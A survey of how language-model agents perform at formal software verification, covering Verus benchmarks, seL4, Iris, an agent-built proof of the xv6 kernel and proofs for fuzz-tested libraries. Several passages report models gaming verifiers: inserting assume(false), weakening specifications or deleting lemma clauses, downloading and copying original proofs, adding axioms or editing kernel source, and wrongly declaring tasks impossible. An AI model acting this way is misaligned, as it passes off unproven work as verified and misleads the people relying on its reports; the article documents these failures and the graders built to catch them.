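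The best language models now rebuild nearly all the proofs in these tests when the lemmas stay in place. If researchers also delete the lemmas, language models still complete most of the shorter proofs but fail on the longest.

### Eight systems written in Rust

For *VeruSAGE-Bench*, Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) made 849 tasks from eight systems that their developers had verified with Verus. For each task, they used Verus's log to find every definition that the proof of one function depends on, and copied those definitions into a single file. They then deleted the proof annotations and told Verus to accept the specifications of all the other functions without checking them. In 460 tasks, the human proof had used lemmas, and the file keeps the statements of these lemmas but not their proofs.

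An average file has 954 lines, about half of them specification, and the human-written proof is 54 lines. Only one of those 54 is a loop invariant, because systems code contains few loops. Skill at the loop benchmarks therefore helps little with these proofs, which depend more on lemmas, induction and special solvers for bit operations.

Yang and colleagues tried two kinds of agent. One was a general coding agent with a short prompt, access to Verus and its standard library, and a program that detects cheating. It decided when to stop. The other was a specialised agent, limited to 20 steps or 20 minutes, in which a planner chose among more than 16 helpers for jobs such as case analysis or arithmetic.

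| Language model | General coding agent | Specialised agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 17% | 41% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 64% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 81% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 94% | not run |

The specialised agent helped the weaker language models, which made many syntax errors, but held back the stronger ones. On one task, Sonnet 4.5 worked through ten small steps with the specialised agent and ran out of time. With the general agent, it solved the same task in two and a half minutes by writing 53 lines at once and correcting them twice. Even for Sonnet 4.5, only 3% of successes with the general agent came on the first run of Verus. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026) later got o4-mini to 58.5% by tuning the specialised agent.

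Success also varied by system. The last column of the next table shows how Opus 4.5 did when Yang and colleagues removed the lemmas altogether, and it covers only the tasks whose human proof used lemmas.

| System | Tasks | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 without lemmas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anvil, logic library | 104 | 100% | 100% | 100% of 83 |
| Node Replication, data replication | 29 | 100% | 100% | 100% of 5 |
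| Vest, binary parsers | 22 | 100% | 100% | 100% of 4 |
| Verified storage | 63 | 78% | 97% | 93% of 29 |
| IronKV, key-value store | 118 | 84% | 96% | 97% of 30 |
| Memory allocator | 89 | 90% | 94% | 100% of 47 |
| Atmosphere, operating system | 157 | 83% | 93% | 96% of 71 |
| NRKernel, page tables | 204 | 74% | 91% | 84% of 133 |
| Anvil, cluster controller | 63 | 37% | 83% | 41% of 58 |

The hardest tasks concern a controller for Kubernetes, software that manages programs on a cluster of machines. The human-written proofs for these tasks often strengthen an invariant until it is inductive. Sonnet 4.5 could not do this, and Opus 4.5 failed on 17% of the tasks for the same reason. It spent more than $500 on one of them before stopping without a proof.

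Sonnet 4.5's other failures had more to do with reading code. The storage system uses a macro, a piece of code that generates other code, and Sonnet 4.5 did not work out what the macro generates. NRKernel hides some definitions and provides lemmas about them instead, but Sonnet 4.5 kept trying to see the definitions when the lemmas would have been enough.

Atmosphere's developers had not finished all their proofs, so a model could be tested on lemmas with no known proof. Sonnet 4.5 completed a file with ten unproved lemmas in 12 minutes, for $11. It also identified five lemmas in the file that needed different statements, and human experts agreed about all five. One of these lemmas was the claim that if you drop the first element of a sequence, the rest never contains that element. The sequence 1, 1 is a counterexample, so the lemma needs the condition that no element repeats. The ordinary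 tasks can't test whether a model notices incorrect statements, because people have already corrected them.

Sonnet 4.5 also completed 23 of 25 other unfinished proofs in Atmosphere. People had already written most of the argument for 17 of the 25. Sonnet 4.5 finished 16 of these 17 when given that work, but only 6 when it had to start from nothing.

### Taking the lemmas away

Removing the lemmas from the 460 tasks that had them lowered Opus 4.5's success rate only from 92% to 87%, though the average cost rose to $52 a task. Most of these tasks are still fairly small. Silva, Afonso and colleagues (2026), in *SeVerus*, tested newer language models on whole chains of lemmas. They took theorems and functions that nothing else in a project depends on and made a series of tasks, or levels, from each. The first level omits the proof of a single lemma. Later levels omit more, and the last gives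 the model the code and specifications but none of the supporting lemmas.

The main test used 60 such targets from six Verus projects and allowed $5 per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol proved 52 of the 60 at the last level, but it solved only 35% of all the levels more often than not. All eight targets it failed to finish have at least 86 levels, and it finished every target with fewer than 50.

Both scores describe the same run. The score by targets is high because many targets are short, while the score by levels is low because a few are very long. A single theorem from Anvil supplies 894 of the 2,784 levels. The theorem is that four Kubernetes controllers sharing a cluster are safe and eventually settle into a stable state. Its human proof has 655 lemmas, and Sol got no further than level 23, where nearly all of those lemmas are still available. Sol reached level 62 of 214 on a theorem from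 NRKernel, which is that removing an address from a page table removes exactly that address and preserves the table's invariants.

In a project that verifies Raft, the difficulty was concentrated in three inductive lemmas from Raft's safety proof. Every task from level 112 to level 223 of the project's longest target includes these lemmas. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper language model, failed repeatedly in this range, and each time it proved every lemma except those three. TLAPS-Bench found the same weakness with formal models of production systems.

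When Sol succeeded without the human lemmas, it rarely reinvented them. In 32% of the tasks with deleted lemmas it wrote no new lemmas, and in 53% it wrote entirely different ones. There is usually more than one way to divide up a proof, so a language model doesn't need to find the human one.

### seL4's own tactics

The seL4 proofs in Isabelle consist mostly of tactics, commands that each transform the remaining goals, and the developers built some custom tactics for reasoning about kernel code. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a short theorem to show why this was a problem for general language models. The theorem is that if the kernel's memory contains no dangling pointers, swapping two valid capabilities (tokens that give threads access to kernel objects) does not create any.

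The human proof has three steps. The first replaces "swap" with its definition. The second alternates between two tactics until no goals remain. One tactic, wp, works backwards through the code from the condition that must hold at the end to find what must hold at the beginning. It applies lemmas about each operation, and the author supplies an extra one about writing a single capability. The other tactic simplifies whatever wp leaves. The third step declares the proof finished.

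Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 both recognised the setting and picked some of the right tactics. However, they misused the wp tactic and cited lemmas that don't exist, and several rounds of error messages didn't help. The argument itself is easy, but both models lacked knowledge of how wp behaves and what the seL4 library contains. Reading published proofs is of limited help with this, because the text of a proof lists the tactics but not the goals left after each one.

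Two groups therefore trained small language models on the goals as well. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used about 200,000 steps from the seL4 proofs, each with an explanation of how it changes the remaining goals. Their system, AutoReal, has 7 billion parameters and can run locally. It writes a whole proof without consulting Isabelle along the way. AutoReal proved 341 of 660 theorems, or 51.67%. The best earlier result was 27.06%, from Selene, a project that used GPT-4.

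The two results aren't directly comparable. Selene used a different set of 340 theorems, and AutoReal had up to 256 attempts at each of its own. AutoReal also received the definitions and lemmas used in the human proofs. On a subset of 105 theorems, the language model proved one before training, 24 after training, and 57 when it was also given those definitions and lemmas. So more than half of the 57 proofs depended on knowing which facts the human author had chosen.

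He and colleagues consulted Isabelle after every step instead, in a loop that combines a small language model with conventional tools:

1. Propose. The language model reads the remaining goals and suggests 128 possible next steps.
2. Repair. Isabelle tries each suggestion. If it rejects one, fixed rules alter the step, either by keeping its lemmas and trying other common tactics, or by replacing a lemma that doesn't exist with real ones that have similar names.
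3. Search. The program discards results that duplicate others or that have a counterexample. It ranks the rest by the language model's confidence and goes back to the first step with the best few.

Discarding duplicates and false goals saves a lot of work. For one theorem about adding signed numbers, the language model suggested 8,445 steps. About 44% led to duplicates, and about half of the remainder led to false goals. If the search runs out of attempts, the program passes the 16 most promising results to Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that tries several automatic provers.

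This system proved 77.6% of about 2,800 seL4 theorems, while Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3%. It also proved more than two thirds of the theorems in parts of seL4 that He and colleagues had kept out of the training data. Its success rate fell as proofs got longer, to about 20% for theorems whose human proof has more than ten lines. Most failed searches got well past ten steps before they ran out of attempts, but the most common error, about 60% of the total, was citing a fact that doesn't exist.

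### Newer general language models

Those seL4 results use small trained language models, and the general models that failed on the swap theorem date from late 2025. More recent general models can handle specialised tactics when they work as agents and can read the library. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, tested Claude Opus 4.7 on Iris, a Rocq framework for proofs about programs whose threads share memory. A single Iris lemma can take an expert days. For each lemma, they removed the proof, left everything around it unchanged, and gave the model the failing line and the open goal after every rejected attempt.

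Opus 4.7 proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, 79.2% of them at the first attempt and the rest with at most 28 of the 30 retries available. This took about 380 hours of the language model's time. The model also proved all 217 lemmas in a set about Rust's standard library, including the locks that threads use to share data. Here too, people had already divided the work into lemmas, and the model proved them one at a time with the surrounding library in place.

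Results in Lean are just as high. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) covers 100 tasks from VeriSoftBench, a benchmark of proofs from software repositories. Claude Fable 5 solved 96 of them with an ordinary coding agent and all 100 with the paper's additions. But the choice of agent still mattered for GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 100 tasks through one coding agent and 67 through another at the same effort setting.

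### What pushes the scores up or down

Most of these projects published their proofs long ago, so a language model may have seen them in training or may look them up. In a first round of the SeVerus tests, GPT-6 Sol downloaded the original repository in 11 attempts and copied the proofs. Silva and colleagues discarded that round and cut off network access, but a model could still remember proofs from its training.

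The best evidence on whether the models had memorized existing proofs comes from Atmosphere, because its code was not yet public when Yang and colleagues began their tests. Opus 4.5 solved 93% of the Atmosphere tasks and 94% overall, so memorization can't explain much of its score. Sonnet 4.5's proofs also typically shared only 6.5% of their lines with the human versions, but this is weaker evidence, since a model could have memorized the key idea of a proof and expressed it differently.

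Tests that move to another proof assistant have the same limitation. Opus 4.7 proved 72 Iris lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean, but people had already proved the corresponding lemmas in Rocq. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 proved in Lean all 1,325 theorems in a set about competition programs. The corresponding Verus proofs had been public since May 2026, and according to the paper, Opus 5.5 may have remembered an invariant from them.

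Retries also raise scores. That is fine for someone who just wants a proof, but it makes scores hard to compare. AutoReal's 51.67% would have been 37.12% with five attempts per theorem instead of 256. Opus 5.5 proved 71% of the competition theorems at the first official check and needed up to seven tries for the rest. Three runs of o4-mini on 100 VeruSAGE-Bench tasks each solved about 40, but together they solved 56.

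Budgets matter for the same reason. Of Sol's 107 failed attempts in the SeVerus tests, 88 ended because the $5 budget ran out. Luna's tokens cost about one-eighteenth as much, and it matched Sol's 35% success rate at about a fifth of the total cost. In 17 failed attempts, Luna gave up and declared the task impossible, but in six of those cases it solved the same level in another attempt.

A high success rate can also come mostly from easy lemmas. He and colleagues' system proved 77.6% of seL4 theorems, but those theorems account for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs. Selene had reported a score of 27.06% on a selection of theorems with many one-line proofs. When He and colleagues ran its method with the newer GPT-4o on their own selection, it scored 5.6%. In *Vero* (2026), the strongest agent met over 80% of individual specifications but completed only 27 of 43 whole repositories.

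Some tasks are unfairly hard. He and colleagues found genuine counterexamples while searching for proofs of 23 of 241 theorems that their system had failed to prove, probably because extracting the theorem from seL4 had dropped an assumption. *ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 280 hard proof tasks in Rocq, 80 of them about Linux kernel code. The agent proved 60%, against 47% for the best earlier system. The other 200 tasks have no human proofs. Earlier systems had solved 88 of them, and nobody knows how many of the rest are provable.

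A language model can pass the verifier by changing the task. In Verus, the line `assume(false)` tells the verifier to accept a contradiction, from which anything follows. An agent can also weaken the specification or edit the code. Graders therefore run a second program that compares each submission with the original. Without access to such a program, Sonnet 4 cheated on 14% of VeruSAGE-Bench tasks, Sonnet 4.5 on 7% and GPT-5 on 2%. With access, each cheated on less than 1.5%. For seL4, *PROMISE* (2026) counts a theorem as solved only if the entire proof file containing it still builds.

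Newer language models also take shortcuts. In the SeVerus tests, 13% of Sol's attempts and 24% of Luna's included a shortcut that Verus alone would have accepted. Most were placeholders for missing lemmas. In one case, Luna proved the first of two facts stated in a lemma and deleted the second. When the grader's program flagged this, Luna restored the second fact and proved both. Sol went on to produce real proofs in 67 of its 72 flagged attempts, and Luna in 101 of 138.

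## Has an AI-assisted proof covered a whole operating system?

Those tests used systems that experts had already specified and mostly verified. In 2026, two MIT researchers directed agents through a much larger job, verifying an existing operating system kernel whose programmers had not planned for proof. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) reports a machine-checked proof in Rocq that covers the entire xv6 kernel, its shell and a few of its programs.

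xv6 is a small Unix-like system that MIT developed in 2006 for its operating systems course, according to MIT's *Xv6, a simple Unix-like teaching operating system*. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 instructions for RISC-V, an open processor design. It is smaller than seL4 but contains more of what people expect from an operating system, including a file system that must survive power failures and a driver for the disk. Several processor cores run the kernel at once, and interrupts can stop it partway through many of its tasks. The proof has about 1.6 million lines and took 102 days, including the time to build MachCSL, the framework it uses.

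### Every execution of a computer

The theorem is about a formal model of a whole computer. Its core is the description of RISC-V processors adopted by RISC-V International, which is written in Sail, a language for defining exactly what each instruction does. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added shared memory, two serial ports, a disk controller, an interrupt controller and a power supply that can fail at any moment.

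In this formal model, eight cores and the devices all run at the same time. Their actions interleave one memory or register access at a time, so other cores and devices can act in the middle of an instruction. For example, while one core translates an address by reading the page table, which maps a program's addresses to physical memory, another core can change an entry in that table. The disk controller reads and writes memory without going through a core. A power failure erases memory, and the next start begins with whatever had reached the disk.

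The kernel theorem assumes that the computer starts with the power off, that each power-on loads the compiled kernel into memory, and that the disk initially holds the image built with that kernel. Under these assumptions, all the kernel's invariants hold in every execution of the formal model.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich draw four corollaries from this. The kernel never fails an internal consistency check, frees the same memory twice or jumps to an arbitrary address. A user program cannot corrupt the kernel's memory, whatever code it contains, and can enter the kernel only through the trap handler, the code that receives requests, errors and interrupts. The file system on the disk stays consistent through any mix of simultaneous requests and power failures. The kernel never uses the hardware in a way the formal model leaves undefined.

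The corollary about user programs has to cover any program, including those not yet written. Its proof is an induction over processor cycles. The processor may fetch any bytes in each cycle, so the proof covers every instruction they could encode. Each instruction either leaves the program confined to its own memory and privileges or transfers control to the trap handler. The first version of the invariant used in the induction also required the core to be awake. That version was not inductive, because a RISC-V instruction available to ordinary programs can put the core to sleep. The invariant now allows sleeping cores, which is harmless because the next timer interrupt returns control to the kernel.

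### What the user sees

A person at the keyboard can't observe the kernel's invariants, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich also proved a theorem about the console. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few specified errors. The theorem also covers commands that print, search and save files, alone or in combination.

| What happens at the console | Status under the theorem |
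| --- | --- |
| The user types `echo hello world`, and the system prints `hello world`. | expected |
| The user saves `again` in a file, switches the power off and on, and prints the file. The system prints `again`. | expected |
| The user types `echo foo`, and the system prints `exec echo failed`. | allowed |
| The user types `echo foo`, and the system prints `bar`. | forbidden |
| The user runs an unverified program in the sandbox. | any output until the next restart |
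| The user overwrites the shell by typing `echo xx > /sh`. | any output, even after a restart |

In the last two cases the theorem no longer constrains the output, but the kernel's own invariants still hold. The sandboxed program can change only files that were already open when it started.

The theorem is short, but it depends on most of the system. For the system to print `hello world`, the first program must launch the shell, and the shell must read the command correctly. The kernel must load `echo` from the disk, give it memory, switch between processes without losing their data, and send the right bytes to the serial port. If a bug in any of these steps could make the system print something else, the theorem would be false.

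### Separation logic

A proof that directly considered every interleaving of eight cores and several devices would be unmanageable. Separation logic avoids this by dividing the state into parts and tracking which piece of the proof owns each part. Only one piece can own a memory location at a time, and that piece specifies the location's value. Nothing else can then read or change the location, so reasoning about it doesn't have to account for what the rest of the computer is doing.

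Each function's specification lists the registers and memory locations the function needs to own when it starts and those it passes on when it finishes. Everything else stays with the caller, unchanged. A proof about a function that uses two registers therefore need not mention the other registers, the disk or the other cores.

Shared data needs one more idea. Suppose a function takes a lock, adds one to a shared counter called `count`, and releases the lock. Every core must be able to reach the lock itself, so no single function can own it. It belongs instead to an invariant, which Kaashoek and Zeldovich write in a simplified form as

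∃v. lock ↦ v ∗ ((v = 0 ∗ P) ∨ v = 1)

Here "lock ↦ v" means ownership of the lock's memory location, which contains v. The star means "and, separately", and P is ownership of whatever the lock protects, in this case `count`. So either the lock contains 0 and the invariant owns `count`, or the lock contains 1 and somebody else owns `count`.

1. Take the lock. A single instruction writes 1 into the lock and returns the old value. If the old value was 1, another core has the lock, and the function tries again. If it was 0, the invariant owned `count` until that moment. Now that the lock contains 1, the invariant no longer needs `count`, and the function takes ownership.
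2. Change the counter. The processor may need three instructions to load the number, add one and store it. Another core's change between the load and the store would normally be a danger, but the function owns `count`, so no other core can touch it.
3. Release the lock. Writing 0 restores the first case of the invariant, which requires P, so the function has to give `count` back.

A function that changed `count` without taking the lock could not be proved correct, because it would never own the location. In the earlier example of two workers and a lock, the invariant had to mention both workers. Here each function needs only its own proof, and two functions can't change `count` at once because a location has only one owner at a time.

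Ordinary specifications describe what is true when a function returns, but a processor never stops running, and an interrupt can divert it before the function returns. MachCSL therefore proves that the processor can keep running safely forever from the function's first instruction. The function's proof covers its own instructions, and the caller must supply a proof that continuing from the return address is safe.

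A final theorem, the adequacy theorem, joins these proofs. It shows that every invariant holds when the power comes on, then turns the result into a statement about the computer alone. For the console theorem, that statement no longer mentions ownership. Joining the proofs can expose conflicts between parts that seemed correct separately. For example, xv6 had two ways to send text to the serial port, one for user programs and one for the kernel's own messages. Each had a valid proof, but both proofs assumed ownership of the same output queue, so they could not be combined. This was a real bug, because both paths could find room in the queue at the same moment and overfill it.

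A proof can also use ownership to show why code is safe without an obvious check. xv6 counts the references to each open file and never tests whether the count has overflowed. The proof provides a fixed number of tokens at startup and requires one for every increase, so the count can't exceed the number of tokens. A malicious program file also seemed able to crash the kernel by requesting memory up to a reserved address. But the kernel would have to allocate more physical memory than the machine has before reaching that address, and the proof derives a contradiction from owning that much memory.

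### Why the proof is about the compiled kernel

Most proofs about kernels concern source code, so readers must trust the compiler to translate it correctly. Kaashoek and Zeldovich instead proved their theorem about the bytes in the compiled kernel file. Their proof therefore doesn't rely on the compiler, assembler or linker being correct, and it needs no formal definition of C. It covers boot code and the assembly that switches between processes in the same way as the rest of the kernel. Leip (2026), of the security company Zellic, gives similar reasons in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* for verifying an x86 Linux program in binary form, and adds that this approach can cover programs written in many languages and produced by many compilers.

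The xv6 proof has to justify whatever the compiler did. For example, xv6 finds a process's position in a table by dividing its distance in bytes from the start of the table by 360, the size of one entry. The compiler, GCC, replaces this division with a division by 8 and a multiplication by the hexadecimal number M = 4fa4fa4fa4fa4fa5. The proof includes the argument that this gives the same result. Entry k is 360k bytes from the start of the table, and dividing by 8 gives 45k. Multiplying by M then gives k, because 45 × M leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2^64 and the processor keeps only the last 64 bits of the product.

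With this approach, even a small change to the source can move addresses throughout the kernel and break many proofs. The project switched to a new xv6 version 26 times. Of the 25 updates that Kaashoek and Zeldovich could measure, the median took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The slowest took 12.2 hours, partly because the new source contained an extra check that changed a specification. Together, the 25 updates used 1.8% of the project's agent time. Human proof engineers would be unlikely to do this work after every recompilation, so the approach would hardly be practical without agents.

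### What the researchers did and what the agents did

Kaashoek and Zeldovich chose the theorem, planned MachCSL in detail and took a large part in designing the layers between the hardware and the system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. They also had to work out much of the scheme for which locks and invariants own which data, because the agents were poor at reasoning about concurrency. Agents running in Claude Code wrote 1,266,274 of the 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Conventional tools generated the other 331,166, including the translated processor description and the bytes of the kernel.

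The two researchers typed 6,058 prompts with a median length of 13 words, many of them requests to finish the proof of a named function. The long prompts mostly told the agents which abstraction to use or rejected one the agents had proposed. In the file system, for example, the agents' first specifications described the raw contents of disk blocks and became too long and fragile to finish. The researchers had the agents describe files and directories instead, and the agents then completed the proofs.

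Nobody had to read the proofs, and the researchers could review most intermediate specifications lightly because the final theorem fails to check if two functions' specifications conflict. The final statement still needs careful reading. The researchers discovered at a late stage that one of their theorems, about crash safety, was vacuous.

The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and the project also rented several computers. The agents ran for 2,153 hours in total, with up to eight sessions at once. Even if both researchers had worked all 102 days, their work would total less than seven person-months. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, and CompCert about three, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

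| | seL4 (2009) | xv6 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
| Processor cores | one | eight |
| Interrupts while the kernel runs | at a few chosen points | at any instruction while enabled |
| Address translation | assumptions about the hardware | in the formal model |
| Devices that write directly to memory | excluded | disk controller included |
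| Subject of the proof | C code, with a later extension to the binary | binary |

The difference in cost can't be attributed to the agents alone. Kaashoek is one of the creators of xv6, and he and Zeldovich had been publishing on verified file systems since 2015. They also started with Sail and Iris, the Rocq framework for separation logic, neither of which existed in this form when the seL4 team began. The theorems also differ, since the seL4 proof shows that the kernel matches a complete abstract specification, while the xv6 theorem states that certain invariants hold and that certain commands print the right output.

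The xv6 proof has about 240 lines for each line of kernel code, compared with 23 for seL4. It works one machine instruction at a time and includes proofs about the user programs. The agents also wrote out many steps that a person would leave to an automatic tactic, because the longer version checks faster. Checking everything takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. The researchers later had an agent port the project from Rocq to Lean. The Lean version is about half as long and compiled about five times as fast.

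Earlier projects had achieved parts of this. CertiKOS, a verified kernel from 2016, runs on several cores, but its proof leaves out the hardware's own page-table lookups and devices that write to memory. Hyperkernel, a redesign of xv6, made automatic proof possible by limiting what the kernel does, and has no concurrency. The closest precedent for the method is *Islaris* (Sammler, Hammond and colleagues, 2022), which applies separation logic to machine code using Sail descriptions, but only to small sequential programs. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026), another project with agents, reports five weeks of work on a chain of proofs from application code to a RISC-V chip.

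### Thirteen bugs

The work uncovered ten bugs in the kernel, one in the program `grep`, one in the Sail description of the processor, and one in the tool that translates Sail into Lean.

| Where | Bug | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sail description | When recording that a program had used a page, a core didn't check that the page-table entry was still valid. | A core could restore an entry that another core had removed. |
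| Sail's Lean translation | "A and B" evaluated B even when A was false, and "or" had the same fault. | B could change the state when it should never have run. |
| File system | `iput` marked a file's disk record as free too early. | The disk record could be lost until the next restart. |
| File system | Programs could create files inside deleted directories and follow links out of them. | The kernel could crash. |
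| File system | The number of links to a file could overflow. | Deleting a link then crashed the kernel. |
| File system | A write that failed halfway skipped the log of changes. | A file's contents could later revert by themselves. |
| Scheduler | It turned interrupts back on too early. | A core could go to sleep although a process was ready to run. |
| Starting programs | The kernel didn't clear old instructions from the processor's cache. | A new program could execute parts of an old one. |
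| Ending processes | The kernel changed a process's parent without taking the right lock. | Another core could use the same field at the same time. |
| Serial port | Two output paths used different locks. | The output queue could overflow. |
| Startup | The kernel didn't switch on automatic updating of page-table entries. | On hardware that follows the RISC-V standard, the kernel couldn't handle the resulting errors. |
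| `kill` | `kill(0)` marked an unused process slot. | Some later process would die as soon as it started. |
| `grep` | A line of 1,023 bytes or more looked like the end of the file. | The search stopped without warning. |

The xv6 developers missed the startup bug because they tested their system on QEMU, an emulator that turns on automatic updating by default. The proof exposed the bug because the Sail description follows the standard, where that setting is off.

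The race in `iput`, for example, requires precise timing. Unix keeps a record called an inode for each file on the disk. The inode stores the number of names that refer to the file, and an entry in memory counts the current references to the inode. When `iput` drops the last reference to the inode of a file with no remaining names, it should free the inode for reuse.

The old code marked the inode as free on the disk, released the inode's lock, and only then took a second lock and reduced the count in memory. For a moment between the two locks, the inode was available for reuse although the old reference still counted. Two processes could then act in the following order:

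1. Process 1 deletes a file. `iput` marks the inode as free and releases the first lock. The count in memory is still 1.
2. Process 2 creates a file and receives the same inode. The old entry is still in memory, so the kernel reuses it and raises its count to 2.
3. Process 2 deletes its new file. The file now has no names, but `iput` reduces the count only from 2 to 1. Since this doesn't look like the last reference, `iput` leaves the inode alone.
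4. Process 1 continues and reduces the count from 1 to 0. It has already done its freeing, so it doesn't check again.

The disk now has an inode marked in use but with no name and no user. The space stays lost until a scan at the next startup finds it. Each process ran the code correctly, and the error appears only if the second process creates and deletes its file within that short interval.

The problem came to light in the proof of a different function, `ialloc`, which hands out free inodes. After choosing one, `ialloc` briefly holds no lock, so its proof must show that nobody else can interfere with the new inode in the meantime. The agents couldn't prove this, and it turned out to be false because of `iput`. (In two of their attempts they tried to get around the obstacle, once by changing the kernel's source and once by adding an axiom, and the researchers caught both.)

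The corrected `iput` reduces the count first and marks the inode as free last. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubted this repair at first because it frees an inode using only the inode's number, which no other part of the file system does. After the proof succeeded with the repair, they added it to the official version of xv6.

Apart from these repairs, they made few other changes to the kernel. They prevented process numbers from wrapping around to values already in use, and removed a debugging command that listed processes without taking the proper locks.

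### The limits of the theorem

The theorem covers safety but not progress. A computer that printed nothing would satisfy it, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 in an emulator and see that it responds. The theorem also doesn't formally exclude deadlock, although each function's specification requires it to take locks in a fixed order, which in practice prevents deadlock among the simplest kind of lock. The kernel can still stop by design if it runs out of certain resources, such as space in memory for inodes.

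The theorem doesn't cover information leaks either. The proof shows that one process can't corrupt the kernel, but not that it can't learn another process's secrets. Ruling out leaks would need a different kind of theorem, one that compares runs, because a leak may not be visible in any single run. There is a leak if a process that shouldn't know a secret can see a difference between two runs that differ only in that secret.

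The proof assumes that all writes enter memory in a single sequence. It allows a core to delay making its own writes visible to other cores and to perform its reads out of order. The standard RISC-V rules allow more reordering than this, so the theorem doesn't cover every chip that follows them.

To see whether the formal model matches real behaviour, Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 small test programs on an emulator and, where the hardware allowed, on a RISC-V circuit board and a simulated processor. They then tried to prove that the model allows each result they observed, which revealed 35 discrepancies. The original model made every write visible to all cores at once, and they had to replace it with the present one because of the test results. The original model also handled disk requests strictly in order, while the emulator sometimes reordered them, so the disk driver needed a new invariant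 and new proofs. Some differences remain. For example, the Sail description gives the processor's store of recent address translations one fixed size and layout, although real processors use others.

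## Can widely used libraries be proved free of crashes?

For the xv6 proof, two experts first decided what to prove. Most open-source libraries have no formal specification and nobody to write one, but many have fuzz tests, which feed a program random inputs to see whether it crashes. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem turned such tests into theorems. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries. The project isn't wholly separate from the xv6 work, since Zeldovich co-authored both.

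### From a fuzz test to a theorem

A fuzzer runs a program on enormous numbers of random or slightly altered inputs. To fuzz a library, a developer writes a harness, a short program that passes a block of bytes to the library. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such harnesses continuously for open-source software.

A harness already contains a simple claim, that no block of bytes should make it crash. Fuzzing tests this claim on the inputs it happens to try, and a proof can establish it for all of them. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how Anthropic and Theorem did this for 239 harnesses:

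1. Make errors visible. A C program that reads past the end of an array may carry on with the wrong data. The pipeline therefore compiles C and C++ code with two standard tools, AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, which add checks that stop the program when such an error occurs.
2. Build one program. The compiler combines the library and the harness into a single RISC-V executable that loads no other code when it runs. Its behaviour then depends only on its own instructions, the processor and the operating system.
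3. Generate the theorem. A tool combines the executable with Theorem's formal models of RISC-V and of Linux processes, and states that the program never crashes. Nobody writes any part of this specification by hand.
4. Prove it. A Claude agent writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's proof kernel checks it.
5. Repair bugs. If the agent finds a real bug, it patches the library. The tool generates a new theorem for the patched program, and the agent proves that one.

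The last step makes it easy for the agent to cheat, because a library that does nothing never crashes. The pipeline penalises patches, gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logs every patch for an audit.

The resulting theorem establishes that, for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion, wherever its data lies in memory and however the modelled operating system responds. This also rules out endless loops, which a safety property alone would not. Some harnesses check more than crashes. For example, a harness may compress its input, decompress the result and assert that the output matches the original input. Proving that this assertion never fails also proves that compression loses no data.

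Even with the 64 MB limit, the agent has to find invariants, because a loop that handles one byte per pass can run tens of millions of times, far too many to unroll for a bounded check. Raising the limit requires generating a new theorem and repeating the proof.

The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report. A program of 18,000 instructions takes about 600,000 lines of proof. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, mentions a billion lines, but 239 proofs of 600,000 lines each would total about 143 million, which is closer to OpenNET's figure. Lim and colleagues count the token cost of the proofs among the obstacles to making verification as routine as fuzzing. Another is that the agent can't yet reuse one proof for all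 the programs that depend on the same library.

The 239 theorems are all successes, so they don't give a success rate. Without the number of harnesses on which the agent failed, it's impossible to tell how likely the method is to work on the next library.

### What the conditions exclude

The formal model of Linux allows only one thread, so these theorems do not cover faults like the race in xv6's `iput`, which needs two processes to act within a short interval. They also do not cover programs that load part of their code while running, as many desktop and server programs do.

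The theorem is also about a test build for RISC-V, while most phones, laptops and servers use ARM or x86 processors. A user's copy of the same library contains different instructions, often from a different compiler, and usually lacks the added checks. The proof is good evidence that the user's copy behaves the same way, because both builds come from the same source code, but it doesn't prove it. The x86 program that Leip describes suggests that such proofs don't have to be limited to RISC-V. Zellic and its partner V12 believe their proof is the first published machine-checked proof to cover the whole run of a Linux process on 64-bit x86, including the standard C library.

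Where the agent changed a library, the theorem holds only for the changed version. Anyone still running the old release is using code that has a known bug and that the theorem doesn't cover.

### Bugs that random testing missed

The work uncovered hundreds of bugs, although OSS-Fuzz was already testing these libraries. OpenNET gives the example of libexpat, an XML parser in which certain inputs could overflow a buffer (CVE-2026-56132). The agent also found logic errors.

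Lim and colleagues report that some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. A fuzzer is unlikely to find such a bug because it tries many inputs quickly and so favours short ones, and any large files it did try would also need the right contents. A proof must cover every possible input, including files nobody has constructed. If enough passes through a loop can overflow a counter, no invariant can rule out the overflow, so the proof attempt fails.

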